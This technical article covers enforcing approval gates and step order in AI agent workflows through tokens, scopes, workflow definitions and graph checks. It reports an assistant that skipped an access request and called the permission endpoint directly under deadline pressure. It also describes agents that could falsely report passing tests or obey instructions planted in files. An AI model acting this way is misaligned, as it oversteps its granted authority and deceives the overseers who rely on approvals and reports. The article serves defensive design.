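# Validating workflow definitions for AI agents: preventing step skipping, enforcing approval gates and blocking privilege escalation

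## Workflow definitions, tokens and approval gates

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal by calling software tools that read files, query databases, send messages or change code. It picks each action based on the result of the last one. Organizations now give agents whole procedures, such as refunding a customer or repairing a faulty software package. The order of steps in such a procedure often protects someone. For example, a clerk checks identity before paying out, and a manager approves a change before it goes live.

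A *workflow definition* is a stored description of a procedure's steps, their order, who may perform each, and which need approval. A *step* is one unit of work for an agent, a program or a person. A *prerequisite* is a step that must finish before another may start, and an *approval gate* is a step that finishes only when an authorized person agrees to a stated action. Without a definition that software can check and enforce, an agent may leave out a required step (step skipping), act before approval, or obtain or use more authority than it was given for its task (privilege escalation).

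### How an agent chooses its next action

A language model produces only text. *How tool use works*, from the documentation for Anthropic's Claude models, describes how an application turns that text into actions. The application sends the model the user's message, the name of each available tool and the inputs each tool takes. The model replies with either an answer or a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments. If it is a request, the application runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This repeats until a reply contains no tool request.

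The model executes nothing in this loop, so the application can refuse a tool call before running it. The exceptions are web search and some code execution, which Anthropic runs on its own servers. The application normally sees those calls only after they have finished.

Nothing in the loop enforces the order of steps. If the order is stated only in the prompt, the instruction text that the model reads, it is just one of the inputs the model uses to generate its next request, along with the user's message and all the tool results so far. It makes the right request more likely but doesn't guarantee it. *LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes asking a model what to do next as sampling from a probability distribution, whereas a loop in ordinary code runs exactly as many times as the programmer specified. In the paper's example, a model that has to fetch and summarize eight web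 pages fetches the first one again, misses the fifth or stops early.

The chance of an error also grows with the length of a run. If an agent gets each decision about step order right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will make six decisions without an error about 94% of the time, and fifty about 60% of the time. Real errors are probably not independent, and a model can notice and correct some of its own, so these figures illustrate the trend but don't predict actual failure rates.

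Qi and colleagues conclude that a program should determine the control flow wherever the structure of a task is known, except in open-ended exploration. Their computer-use agent, built that way on Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 86.8% of the tasks in the OSWorld benchmark in 15 steps, compared with 72.1% for the same model on the public leaderboard with up to 100 steps. This suggests that the design is practical, but the benchmark measures task completion, not how often either agent broke a rule about the order of steps.

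According to *Steering Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, Claude obeys a written prohibition most of the time but can break it under pressure, in long sessions, in ambiguous situations, or after reading a file that contains planted instructions. For anything that must never happen, the guide recommends permissions and hooks instead of relying on written instructions. This advice carries some weight because Anthropic has a commercial interest in models that follow instructions. A hook is a command that Anthropic's software runs at a fixed point in the agent's cycle, whatever the model has chosen. A hook placed before tool calls can inspect each request and block it. However, some hooks pass the decision to another model call, so the decision again depends on sampled model output.

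The gap between agents with and without enforcement narrows as models become more capable. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) compares several ways of coupling an agent to a record of its steps, from weak influence to enforcement. Under every coupling short of enforcement, more capable agents got better results. Under enforcement, results stayed flat because the software cannot commit an action that violates the recorded state, so they depended only on whether the record was correct. A team with a very strong model therefore usually gains less from enforcement, and it takes on the risk that the record is wrong.

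### Tokens, scopes and enforcement points

An *enforcement point* is a component outside the model that every action must pass through and that can refuse the action. A blocking hook can serve as one. Others sit at the services the agent calls and rely on credentials. The terms used to describe them come from OAuth 2.0, an internet standard defined in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012).

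Hardt's example is a printing service that needs someone's photos from a photo-sharing site. OAuth lets the owner grant that access without sharing her password, which would expose everything in her account. She authorizes the access through an *authorization server*, which decides whether to issue a token and with which permissions. It gives the printing service an *access token*, a short-lived credential. The *resource server*, which holds the photos, checks that token before it releases anything. The token carries *scopes*, named permissions such as `repo:write`, which lets the holder change a code repository.

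Either server can refuse, so either can serve as an enforcement point. But an ordinary OAuth token isn't tied to a workflow, so one that carries `repo:write` works as well before an approval as after it. *Secure Intent Protocol* (Goswami, 2026) proposes to close this gap with an extension called Agentic JWT, in which the token also includes the workflow and step for which the server issued it. A JWT, or JSON Web Token, is a common format for signed tokens.

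*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes between tool lists, permissions, grants and approvals. The tool list shows what an agent can call, but not what it is allowed to do. A permission allows one specific operation. A grant gives the agent part of a user's authority for a task, under stated conditions. An approval is an explicit confirmation that permits a sensitive operation or widens the grant. Permission at one boundary does not carry over to the next, so an agent that may read a document may still have no right to send it to anyone.

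They also draw on two old computer security principles. Least privilege limits a program to the permissions its work needs. Complete mediation requires a check on every protected operation. Agents make both harder to apply, because they can choose between plans that need different permissions and a single call can affect several other services.

*Guarded Commits* (2026) describes a case where mediation would be incomplete. A team requires human approval before code is merged, but the agent holds a credential that the merge interface accepts, so it can call the interface directly and bypass the approval. The remedy is to give the credential only to a component that checks for approval before merging.

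### Patching a vulnerable package

Goswami's draft includes a five-step workflow in which several agents patch a software package with a known security flaw. The workflow ends when an agent has verified the patch. Adding deployment as a sixth step extends the example to include mistakes that reach users.

| Step | Work | Who performs it | Prerequisites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analyse the package manifest, the file that lists the software's dependencies | Analyser agent | None |
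| 2 | Write a patch plan | Planner agent | 1 |
| 3 | Approve the plan (approval gate) | Authorized person | 1, 2 |
| 4 | Apply the patch | Patcher agent | 1 to 3 |
| 5 | Test the patched package | Verifier agent | 1 to 4 |
| 6 | Deploy it | Deployment agent | 1 to 5 |

Steps 4 and 6 are *privileged steps*, meaning their effects are serious enough for the definition to put an approval gate before them. Step 4 changes the code repository and step 6 changes the running service.

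The deployment agent could skip a step by finding the patch in the repository and calling the deployment tool when nobody has run the tests. The call is well formed and comes from the right agent with a valid token. American Express' *Improving Correctness in Agentic AI with Execution Guardrails* (2026) describes a similar case, in which an agent attempts a money transfer before the transaction has approval, and notes that the action may appear valid on its own. A system can detect the fault only by checking the call against the *workflow state*, the record of which steps of this run are complete, who completed them and with what result.

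Suppose the reviewer at step 3 has not answered by Friday evening. The planner tells the patcher in a note that approval will follow, and the patcher writes to the repository. This is also a kind of step skipping, but no agent can supply the missing approval, because the system needs evidence that a person agreed.

Privilege escalation can happen without any agent exceeding the permissions of its own token. For example, the analyser has read-only access, but it adds to its findings a request that the patcher also change a login file. The patcher, whose token carries `repo:write`, makes the change. Security engineers call the patcher here a confused deputy, meaning a component that another party induces to use its privileges. More directly, the analyser can request `repo:write` from the authorization server and receive it if nobody limited the scopes at step 1.

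Checking a workflow definition before anyone uses it covers every run the definition permits. The check can reveal a path from step 2 to step 4 that avoids the gate, or a read-only step that has write access. Enforcement during a run covers only that run, for example by confirming that this reviewer has approved this plan. If the definition's author marks step 5 as optional by mistake, even perfect enforcement will let an untested patch through. A correct definition, in turn, doesn't restrict the agent if the deployment tool accepts any call with a valid token.

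### Why agents depart from the procedure

The simplest cause is an honest mistake. *PolicyGuide* (2026) warns that customer-service agents may skip or misorder identification, eligibility checks and confirmation. Mistakes also happen when one agent hands work to another. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a reviewing model tasks with an unresolved blocker, such as a missing approval. They confirmed that the model had spotted the problem, then varied the handoff note. Many notes still mentioned the blocker but no longer made clear that it had to be resolved. In one example from the paper, a note describes a missing security review as a formality, and the next agent acknowledges the gap but asks to send the document anyway.

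A better prompt helps a great deal with this cause. Sun and colleagues replayed 64 notes, nearly all of them weakened, through two executor setups, and the executor chose a forbidden action in 85.2% of the 128 runs. A prompt to check for authorization cut that to 1.6%, and a stricter version cut it to zero. The tasks were synthetic and used abstract action labels, and zero failures in 128 runs cannot rule out a true rate of 1% or 2%. The prompts also left the notes unrepaired, so any later agent would have inherited the same weak wording. Repairing the note worked as well as the strict prompt. In a related comparison, an explicit stop label alone cut forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, while restoring only the description of the unmet prerequisite left them at 73.4%.

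An agent may also skip an approval step because it is trying to finish its task. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, the product leader Vivek Vuppala recalls testing an enterprise assistant built to file access requests. A tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was out and that the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, without being told to and without being attacked, the agent skipped the request and tried the permission endpoint, the interface that grants access.

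One anecdote doesn't show how often this happens, but the trigger was an ordinary remark about a deadline, the kind users will make every day. A prompt can make this failure less likely by ruling out direct grants and naming a legitimate route for urgent cases, such as a backup approver. But Anthropic warns that pressure is one of the conditions under which prompted rules fail. Vuppala's remedy is outside the model. The agent's connection can only check access, a separate service holds the permission to change it, and the agent never sees that service's credential.

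Injected instructions come from an attacker who plants text where the agent will read it. In the patching workflow, a comment in the package manifest might claim that the security team has already approved the change. A prompt can tell the agent to treat file contents as information, not instructions. This probably stops crude attempts, but it is a weak defence against a persistent attacker, who can reword the text until some version works. Zhou and Zhang write that a retrieved document may supply facts for a decision but has no authority to permit more. However, the model receives instructions and documents in the same stream of text.

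An agent is compromised when an attacker has altered its prompt, tools or code, or holds its credentials. Prompt instructions don't help, because the attacker either controls the prompt or calls the services without using the model. This is also the hardest cause for an enforcement point to handle, because a compromised agent can submit a false list of completed steps.

A request to deploy an untested patch usually looks the same to the receiving service whether the agent lost track, hurried, or obeyed a planted comment. Vuppala therefore wants the endpoint to refuse the call regardless of the cause. Good prompts are still worth writing, because an agent that follows the procedure is refused less often and stalls less.

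### What the Agentic JWT draft requires

Goswami's proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which published OAuth 2.0. The IETF's tracker lists it as an individual draft with no publication stream, and the June 2026 version expires on 29 December 2026. The draft is not binding, but its section 9.3 is a useful short list of what workflow security involves. In IETF documents, MUST marks an absolute requirement, and SHOULD marks one that an implementer may set aside for good reason.

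Before use, implementations SHOULD validate definitions for properties such as these:

- There are no cycles in agent transitions, so that work cannot pass from planner to patcher and back without end.
- Each step has appropriate scope restrictions. The analyser at step 1 should not be able to get `repo:write`.
- High-privilege operations have the approval gates they require, as step 4 has in step 3.

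During a run, the authorization server MUST do the following:

- Enforce the completion of prerequisite steps before it issues a token.
- Verify that the run has passed the approval gate for any step that needs approval.
- Check the delegation chain against the workflow definition. In general a delegation chain is the sequence of people and agents through which authority reached the agent now acting, but the chain in Goswami's draft lists only agents, from the one that started the work to the current one.
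- Prevent agents from skipping required steps.

The server MUST also control access to the definitions, because anyone who can edit a definition can skip step 3 by deleting it. Only authenticated administrators with suitable privileges SHOULD create or change definitions.

The requirements during a run apply only where the operator has enabled workflow validation. The checks before use are only a SHOULD, so a server could meet every MUST on the list while correctly enforcing a definition that has no gate before deployment. The draft's registration procedure requires the server to validate a new definition's structure and look for duplicates, but it doesn't explain how to find a cycle or decide whether a scope is appropriate.

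## Writing a definition that can be checked

A program can test a rule against a workflow definition only if the definition records the facts that the rule depends on. For example, to confirm that no agent writes to the repository before an approval, the program needs a record of which steps can write, which step is the approval gate and which steps may follow which. If one of these facts appears only in a prompt, the program can't test the rule.

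### The fields of a definition

Every step needs a unique name and a performer, so that software can match a request to a step and refuse the wrong agent. The step's transitions list the steps that may come next, and any condition on a transition must be true before a run can take it. Scopes limit the authority of any token for the step. An approval requirement specifies the gate that the run must pass before the step starts, and the gate lists who may approve. Limits on retries and time determine when the run stops.

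A complete definition of the patching workflow could look like this. The approvers' group, the limits and all the scopes except `repo:write` are illustrative. Time limits apply to each attempt.

| Step | Performer | Scopes | Approval required | Next step and condition | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Analyse | Analyser agent | `repo:read` | None | 2 | 2 retries, 10 minutes |
| 2. Plan | Planner agent | `repo:read` | None | 3 | 2 retries, 10 minutes |
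| 3. Approve the plan (gate) | Any member of the security approvers group | None | None | 4 if approved, otherwise stop | 3 days |
| 4. Patch | Patcher agent | `repo:write` | Step 3 | 5 | 1 retry, 10 minutes |
| 5. Test | Verifier agent | `repo:read`, `test:run` | None | 6 if all tests pass, otherwise stop | 2 retries, 30 minutes |
| 6. Deploy | Deployment agent | `deploy:production` | Step 3 | End | No retries, 15 minutes |

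The definition as a whole also needs an identifier, a version number and a starting step.

The columns for scopes and approvals overlap on purpose. If someone deletes the approval requirement from step 4, a program can still detect that the step has `repo:write` and report write access without an approval. If the scopes weren't listed, the program couldn't distinguish step 4 from a step that never needed approval.

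A condition is only as reliable as the data it reads. The condition after step 5 should use a result recorded by the test software, because a verifier agent could otherwise report a pass without running the tests. Amazon Web Services (AWS) warns in *AGENTSEC06-BP02 Implement workflow orchestration security controls* that crafted input can push a workflow onto an unexpected path. It recommends rejecting input that doesn't match the expected format before it reaches an agent.

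Limits are easy to forget because a workflow runs without them. In AWS Step Functions, a service that runs workflows from stored definitions, a task without a stated time limit gets 99,999,999 seconds, or a little over three years, according to AWS's *Task workflow state*. If an approval gate stays open for even a few weeks, the approver may agree to a plan for a manifest that has since changed.

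### The ordered list in the Agentic JWT draft

Goswami's draft stores a workflow as an identifier and an ordered array of steps. Each step has up to five fields:

- `step_id`, the step's unique name
- `required`, whether later steps depend on it
- `requires_approval`, whether it needs an earlier approval
- `approval_gate`, whether it is itself a gate
- `agent_id`, the agent that may perform it (optional)

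The record has no transitions, so a step's position in the array determines its order. When an agent requests a token for a step, the server checks that every required step earlier in the array has been completed. If the step needs approval, the server also checks that the run has completed the nearest earlier gate.

The draft's registration example adds no further fields. Its gate has no `agent_id`, and there is no field for the person or group whose approval counts. The example also puts the steps in a JSON object (a set of named entries) instead of an array, even though JSON objects have no inherent order, as stated elsewhere in the draft. Many programs preserve the written order, but software that sorts the names alphabetically would put `step_10_report` ahead of `step_1_analyze_manifest`. The server would then require no earlier steps before the tenth, and an agent could perform it first.

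This record supports only part of the validation that the draft recommends. A cycle check on the steps always passes, because a list that contains each step once cannot loop. The draft recommends ruling out cycles in transitions between agents, but the record doesn't show which agent may hand work to which. The record also contains no scopes, so a program cannot check scope restrictions unless an operator keeps the scopes in a separate table and checks it together with the record.

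A program can confirm that every step with `requires_approval` set to true has a gate before it, but it can't detect a high-privilege step where the author set the field to false by mistake. The nearest-gate rule can also apply an approval to steps the team didn't intend it to cover. If the team adds deployment as a sixth step that requires approval, the approval of the plan at step 3 satisfies the rule, even though the approver hasn't seen the patch or the test results. The table above has the same weakness, but it names the gate, so a reviewer can notice the problem and add another gate after step 5.

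### Graphs and state machines

Suppose the team adds a licence scan that could run alongside the tests. In an ordered list, the scan has to come before or after them. If the team places it after the tests and marks it optional to avoid the wait, deployment can go ahead without it.

A directed graph, a set of steps joined by arrows, solves this with arrows from step 4 to both the tests and the scan, and from each of them to step 6. However, the definition must state whether two arrows leaving a step mean "do both" or "choose one", and whether two arrows entering a step mean "wait for both" or "wait for either". If step 6 waits for either, a quick licence scan could trigger deployment while the tests are still running.

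A state machine also tracks the current state of a run and uses conditions to select the next state. It could send a run back to planning after a failed test, count the attempts and stop after the second. But under the draft's test, the approval from the first attempt would still be on the list of completed steps, so the patcher could apply a new plan that nobody had approved. The definition therefore has to remove steps 2 to 5 from that list when the run returns to planning. The draft also recommends against cycles between agents, and the return path creates one, so the table above ends the run after a failed test and leaves someone to start a new one.

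| Form | Branches | Parallel steps | Loops | What a checker has to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered list | Only by marking steps optional | No | No | Read the list once |
| Directed graph | Yes | Yes, if the meaning of the arrows is stated | Yes, but without a limit | Follow the arrows from the start |
| State machine | Yes, with conditions | Yes, if the language provides them | Yes, with a limit | Follow the arrows and work out which conditions can hold |

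Ten two-way choices in a row give 1,024 routes through a workflow, but a program can search the graph without listing them all, by visiting each step and arrow once. Conditions are harder to check because ten yes-or-no facts can combine in 1,024 ways at every step.

A checker can avoid that work by ignoring the conditions and assuming a run can take any listed transition. It will then find every path around a gate, along with some that no run could take. It has to make this assumption anyway when a condition depends on a model's answer, which nobody can predict. An ordered list is enough for a fixed sequence, provided each step also records its scopes and approvers. Otherwise, a state machine with few, simple conditions is probably the best compromise.

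### Order in AWS Step Functions

A Step Functions definition is a state machine in JSON. `StartAt` names the first state, and each state either names its successor in `Next` or ends the run. AWS's *State machine structure in Amazon States Language for Step Functions workflows* explains that the order of the states in the file doesn't affect the order in which they run. Putting the steps in a JSON object, as in Goswami's registration example, is harmless here because every transition is explicit.

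Steps 5 and 6 of the patching workflow could be connected like this:

```json
"TestPatch": {
  "Type": "Task",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:lambda:us-east-1:123456789012:function:test-patch",
  "Credentials": { "RoleArn": "arn:aws:iam::123456789012:role/verifier" },
  "TimeoutSeconds": 1800,
  "Retry": [ { "ErrorEquals": ["States.Timeout"], "MaxAttempts": 2 } ],
  "Next": "CheckResult"
},
"CheckResult": {
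  "Type": "Choice",
  "Choices": [
    { "Variable": "$.passed", "BooleanEquals": true, "Next": "Deploy" }
  ],
  "Default": "Stop"
}
```

In Step Functions, an agent can do the work inside a task, but the workflow definition determines which state comes next. The run reaches `Deploy` only if the test returns `passed` as true.

`Credentials` names a role, a set of AWS permissions, that Step Functions takes on before it calls the function. If a task doesn't name one, Step Functions uses the state machine's own role, so each such task gets every permission that any of them needs. A definition can also compute the role from the run's input. This is convenient when one workflow serves several accounts, but a program that checks the definition before the run can't tell which permissions the step will have.

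AWS also offers a validator that teams can run during code review or before saving a change. It reports faults such as a `Next` value that matches no known state. According to AWS's *ValidateStateMachineDefinition*, a result of "OK" means the validator found no syntax errors. A definition that goes straight from planning to patching could therefore pass.

### Hiding actions and forcing transitions in Agent Script

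Agent Script is Salesforce's language for defining agents that combine fixed logic with a language model. It can restrict the order of work in two ways. The phrase `available when` hides an action from the model until a condition holds. Salesforce says this is partly to prevent customers from persuading the model to use features they aren't allowed to access. A conditional transition moves the conversation to a required step as soon as its condition holds, without leaving the decision to the model.

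Salesforce's *Agent Script Pattern* uses identity verification to explain the difference between hiding actions and forcing a transition. If the script only hides the order-management actions from unverified users, the agent can keep choosing actions that don't need verification and never ask the user to verify their identity. A conditional transition at the top of the instructions sends every unverified user to the verification subagent, a smaller agent for that one job, before the model receives any prompt. After verification, the process starts again and the condition no longer applies.

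In the patching workflow, hiding the deployment action until the tests pass would stop the agent from using it too early. But the agent could still skip the tests and report that the patch is finished. A forced transition to testing after step 4 would ensure that testing starts. A team that wants to prevent both problems should use both controls. The deployment service also needs its own check in case a call arrives by another route.

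Both methods depend on what sets the variable in the condition. For long conversations, Salesforce's *Agent Script Example* uses a variable to select the next subagent, and the model sets it after judging the customer's answer. This is reasonable for deciding whether an answer is complete. For an approval, the approval service should set the variable, because otherwise the model could set it and continue without approval.

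### Plans that an agent writes at run time

Sometimes nobody can write the procedure in advance. AWS's security guidance covers workflows with a fixed path in JSON and workflows in which an orchestrator agent decides during the run which other agents to call, and it applies most of its controls to both. But if the orchestrator decides one call at a time, software has no definition to check before the work begins. To make that check possible, the orchestrator would first have to write a complete plan in the same format as any other definition.

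If the procedure is known and only the details vary, the agent should fill in an approved template. In the patching workflow, it could choose the package and the new version but could not add, remove or reorder steps. Engineers check the template once, and on each run software checks only the agent's values, for example by confirming that the package appears in the manifest. A template can still allow open-ended work. In step 1, the analyser could use any method to investigate, as long as its scopes remain read-only.

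If the plan needs steps or transitions that no template contains, the system should validate it as a new definition. For example, fixing a flaw might require the agents to patch three services in a particular order, with a database change in between. The system must finish validating the plan before the first step runs, and must validate it again whenever the agent revises it.

The agent should not decide which of its own steps need approval. It could mark a step with `repo:write` as needing none, either by mistake or because of a planted instruction. The rules should therefore be kept outside the plan. One rule might require an approval gate before every step with `repo:write`, and another might require passing tests before every deployment. The scopes for each step should come from a list of tools that the agent can't edit.

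Even then, automated checks catch only violations of rules that someone thought to write. A plan that deletes a backup before changing the database might satisfy every rule, so a person should review any new plan with privileged steps. This review delays new plans, which is a good reason to prefer templates for privileged work.

In Goswami's reference implementation, registering a plan requires an administrator's token with the scope `register:intent`, and requesting an intent token requires a different scope, `generate:intent-token`. If the agent's application holds both scopes, it can register a plan with no approval gate and then follow that plan exactly. A separate service should therefore validate plans and hold the registration scope.

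### Protecting the definition from unauthorized changes

The draft lists tampering with workflow definitions as one of twelve threats. An attacker could use stolen administrator credentials or a flaw in the authorization server to change a definition so that it permits transitions the original ruled out. Access control is one of the draft's countermeasures, but it doesn't stop someone who has an administrator's credentials.

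AWS recommends letting only specific people change workflows, and only on specific state machines. It also recommends storing definitions as code under version control, which records changes. A team can also require review, so that one stolen account is not enough to delete an approval gate. To do this, the team lets only its release software write to the live system and sets that software to accept only changes that a second person has approved.

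Requiring the same review for every change would encourage people to bypass it. AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* proposes three levels of review for changes to agents, each starting with automated tests. Minor wording changes need only these tests. New tool integrations also need a colleague's review. Changes that increase an agent's autonomy or modify its safeguards need approval from several people, including a technical lead and a business owner.

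In a workflow definition, removing a gate, widening a scope or adding a path to a privileged step should count as the highest level of change. Software should determine the level by comparing the old and new definitions, because the person making the change could describe a deleted gate as a minor edit.

AWS also recommends automatic rollback when quality falls after a release. A rollback could restore a definition from before the team added a gate, so the release software should check the old version against the current rules before restoring it.

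### Tying each run to one version

An identifier alone doesn't determine what a definition contains. Goswami's draft uses `auto-patch-workflow-v1` for two different procedures. In the registration example, patching is the fourth step and follows an approval gate. In the sample token request, patching is the third step, and the only completed steps are analysis and planning. This is probably an editing mistake, but an investigator who found only that identifier in a log could not tell whether the procedure had required approval.

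Step Functions can save a definition as a numbered version that nobody can edit afterwards. AWS's *State machine versions in Step Functions workflows* says the service never reuses a number, even if someone deletes the version. An ordinary update doesn't publish a version by default, so teams have to request one. They can also start runs through an alias, which AWS's *State machine aliases in Step Functions workflows* describes as a name that can point to two versions at once. The log must record which version each run used.

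A cryptographic hash, a short value computed from the full text of the definition, gives a stronger link because in practice any change to the text produces a different value. Two files can contain the same definition with different spacing or a different order of entries, so software should convert the definition to a standard form before computing the hash. The draft already requires this conversion for the hashes that identify agents.

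At the start of a run, the system computes the workflow definition's hash, confirms that it is on a list of approved hashes and stores it in the workflow state. The authorization server then includes the hash in every token for that run and refuses to issue one if the stored definition no longer matches. The list needs separate access controls so that someone who can change the definition can't also approve its new hash.

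Goswami's terminology section mentions a `workflow_hash` in the token to tie a run to one definition, but the draft's list of token contents doesn't include it. The token does contain a hash of the completed steps, but it is computed only from their names. If an attacker sets `requires_approval` to false at step 4 and keeps the names, that hash doesn't change. Implementers who want to tie a run to its definition must add the `workflow_hash` field themselves.

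### Runs in progress when the definition changes

In Step Functions, runs in progress keep the definition and role they started with, and AWS's *UpdateStateMachine* warns that runs started immediately after an update may still use the old ones. A team that adds a missing gate should wait a few seconds before starting new runs, or start them from a specific version.

A run that keeps its old definition can still change its behavior partway through. *How to do blue-green deployment for Step Functions* (2019) points out that the functions a run calls may change while it is in progress. A patching run could keep its original step 5 but call a new test function that checks less. The definition should therefore name a fixed version of each function, so that its hash also covers the function versions.

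Under Goswami's draft, the server uses an agent's latest registration, but the draft has no version field for workflows and no rule for runs in progress. If a server looked up the current definition at each token request, changes would take effect mid-run. A new required step near the beginning would block runs that had already passed that point. If someone removed both the gate and the approval requirement at step 4, the patcher could proceed immediately in every run waiting for approval.

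Runs should normally finish under the definition they started with, so that the approver and the agents work from the same procedure throughout. If a change fixes a security fault, however, the operator should stop unfinished runs before their next privileged step and restart them under the new version. For example, if the old definition allowed deployment without tests, each unfinished run could still deploy an untested patch. Work from a completed step can carry over only if the new definition leaves that step and all earlier steps unchanged.

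## Checking the steps for cycles and for paths that avoid an approval

A validator can treat any workflow definition as a directed graph, with steps as nodes and transitions as arrows. Suppose the team that runs the patching workflow adds two transitions. If the tests fail at step 5, a run may return to step 2 for a new plan. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, a run may go straight from the plan at step 2 to the patch at step 4. The arrows are now 1→2, 2→3, 3→4, 4→5 and 5→6, plus a retry arrow 5→2 and an emergency arrow 2→4.

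The emergency arrow lets a run avoid the approval gate at step 3. The retry arrow can let an old approval cover a new plan, which is harder to notice. A validator can find both problems by searching the graph, but it should first confirm that the graph is complete.

### Missing references and unreachable steps

A dangling reference is a transition to or from a step that doesn't exist, usually because someone renamed or deleted the step. The validator checks that the starting step and both ends of every transition appear in the list of step names. car_workflow, a workflow library for Rust, also checks the steps that undo earlier work after a failure. Where a definition lists prerequisites instead of transitions, the validator checks those names, as Cyclium does for each step's `depends_on` entries. The author should fix these errors before going further, because a search that ignores a broken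 transition examines a different workflow from the one the author intended.

To find unreachable steps, the validator begins at the starting step, follows every arrow and marks each step it reaches. Any step left unmarked is unreachable. The search handles each step and each arrow at most once, so for a workflow with *n* steps and *m* arrows, its running time grows in proportion to *n* + *m*, written O(*n* + *m*).

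An unreachable step may be harmless, but it may also be the approval gate. If someone changes the arrow 2→3 to 2→4 by mistake, every run skips step 3 and goes directly from planning to patching. car_workflow reports an unreachable step only as a warning and still returns the definition as valid. A warning is reasonable for an unused reporting step, but an unreachable gate or required step should be an error.

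### Steps from which a run cannot finish

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that extracts workflow graphs from four agent frameworks and checks them before use. In the paper's opening example, a developer adds a drafting step for normal-priority emails but forgets to connect it to the sending step, so the workflow for those emails stops after the draft. The tool finds this dead end by looking for steps that have no outgoing arrow and aren't declared as exits.

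A run can also get stuck in a cycle with no way out. A search for dead ends misses such a cycle because every step in it has an outgoing arrow. In one of their test workflows, a group of brainstorming agents took turns forever because no arrow led from the group to the exit. The tool catches these cycles by searching backwards from the exits. If the forward search from the start reached a step but the backward search didn't, a run can enter that step but can't finish from it. The backward search also takes linear time.

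In the patching workflow, the author must declare the stop that follows a refused approval as an exit, or the validator will report it as a dead end. Passing this check means only that a route to an exit exists. With the retry arrow, every step can still reach step 6, but a run whose tests keep failing could loop indefinitely.

### Finding cycles with Kahn's algorithm

Kahn's algorithm is a standard way to find out whether a graph contains a cycle:

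1. Count the arrows that enter each step.
2. Put every step with a count of zero in a queue.
3. Take a step from the queue and delete it with its outgoing arrows. Subtract one from the count of each step those arrows entered, and add any step whose count falls to zero to the queue.
4. Repeat until the queue is empty. If any steps are left, the graph contains a cycle.

The method works because a graph without cycles always has at least one step that no arrow enters, and deleting that step leaves another graph without cycles. A step on a cycle always has an arrow from the step before it, so its count of incoming arrows never reaches zero. The running time is O(*n* + *m*), because the algorithm deletes each step and each arrow at most once.

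Without the retry arrow, the algorithm deletes all six steps in order. The retry arrow runs from step 5 to step 2, which already has an arrow from step 1. Deleting step 1 removes only the arrow from step 1, so the queue empties with five steps left. Step 6 isn't on the cycle, but it remains because it comes after step 5.

The leftover steps therefore make a poor error message. A depth-first search gives a better one because it can report the cycle itself, 2→3→4→5→2. It follows one path as far as possible and checks for an arrow back to a step already on that path. The Rust scheduler taskgraph uses Kahn's algorithm to check the graph before execution, while car_workflow uses depth-first search but reports only that a cycle exists.

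### Cycles of steps and cycles of agents

The cycles that Goswami's draft recommends ruling out are between agents, not steps. To find them, a validator needs a graph with one node per agent and an arrow from one agent to another wherever a step by the first leads directly to a step by the second.

An agent can appear twice in a workflow that has no cycle of steps. Suppose the analyser, which reads the manifest at step 1, also scans the patched package after step 4 to confirm that the flaw is gone. The steps still form a straight line, and every run ends. But the agents form a cycle, because the work passes from analyser to planner to patcher and back to the analyser (leaving out the human approver). The draft's recommendation, read literally, would rule out this reasonable workflow.

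If the steps form a cycle, the agents that perform them also form one, unless a single agent performs them all. A ban on agent cycles is therefore stricter than a ban on step cycles in nearly every case, but the extra strictness doesn't prevent any endless runs. It is better to apply the cycle check to steps and report agent cycles as warnings. The draft allows this because its recommendation is a SHOULD. It also recommends limiting the depth of delegation, which covers agents that keep handing work to each other within a step.

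### Banning loops or limiting them

Ema's *Workflow Validation*, the documentation for a commercial agent builder, lists any circular dependency as an error. The original patching definition, without the retry arrow, already meets this rule. After a failed test, the next run starts with an empty record, so an approval from the failed attempt can't carry over. The disadvantage is that a person has to restart the work and the analyser has to repeat step 1.

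The alternative is to allow loops but limit them. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) studies workflows in which a failure can send work back to a finished step, which the paper calls a repair. Each repair resets the retry limits of the steps it reruns. If every step has its own repair limit, two steps can send work back to each other forever, because each repair resets the other step's limit. The paper's proof that a run terminates therefore requires one repair limit for the whole run.

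They also give a formula for the worst case. If a run may make *R* repairs, total attempts are at most (*R* + 1) times the number allowed without repairs. The patching definition allows three attempts each at analysis, planning and testing, two at patching, and one each at approval and deployment, or 13 in total. One repair raises the formula's limit to 26, but the actual maximum is 22 because the retry arrow repeats only steps 2 to 5. An operator can calculate either figure before the run starts.

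car_workflow permits cycles, warning the author to set a limit on iterations. It also has a separate loop construct that requires a limit, but it rejects an approval gate as the body of such a loop because the run can't pause there. An author who moves the gate outside the loop to satisfy this rule might let one approval cover every plan the loop produces.

*Guarded Commits* requires a graph without cycles, so a team that wants retries must copy the loop's steps once for each permitted attempt. With one retry, the patching workflow would have steps 2a to 5a for the first attempt and 2b to 5b for the second. This makes the definition longer but gives each attempt its own named gate.

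For privileged work, banning loops is usually better than limiting them. A patch that has failed its tests probably needs a person's attention anyway, and the checks on approvals are simpler without loops. Limited loops make more sense where failures are frequent and the repeated steps are harmless.

### Finding paths that avoid the gate

A gate *dominates* a step if every path from the start to that step passes through the gate. To test this, the validator deletes the gate and its arrows, then searches from the start. Deleting the gate leaves every path that avoids it intact, so if the search can't reach the step, the gate dominates that step. If the search does reach the step, the route it took avoids the gate. One search is enough even if the graph has a loop and therefore infinitely many paths.

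In the example, deleting step 3 removes the arrows 2→3 and 3→4. The remaining arrows are 1→2, 2→4, 4→5, 5→6 and 5→2. A search from step 1 reaches step 2 and then step 4, so the check fails and the validator can report the path 1→2→4. Without the emergency arrow, the search reaches only steps 1 and 2, so the check passes. The check then also passes for deployment at step 6, because every path to step 6 goes through step 4.

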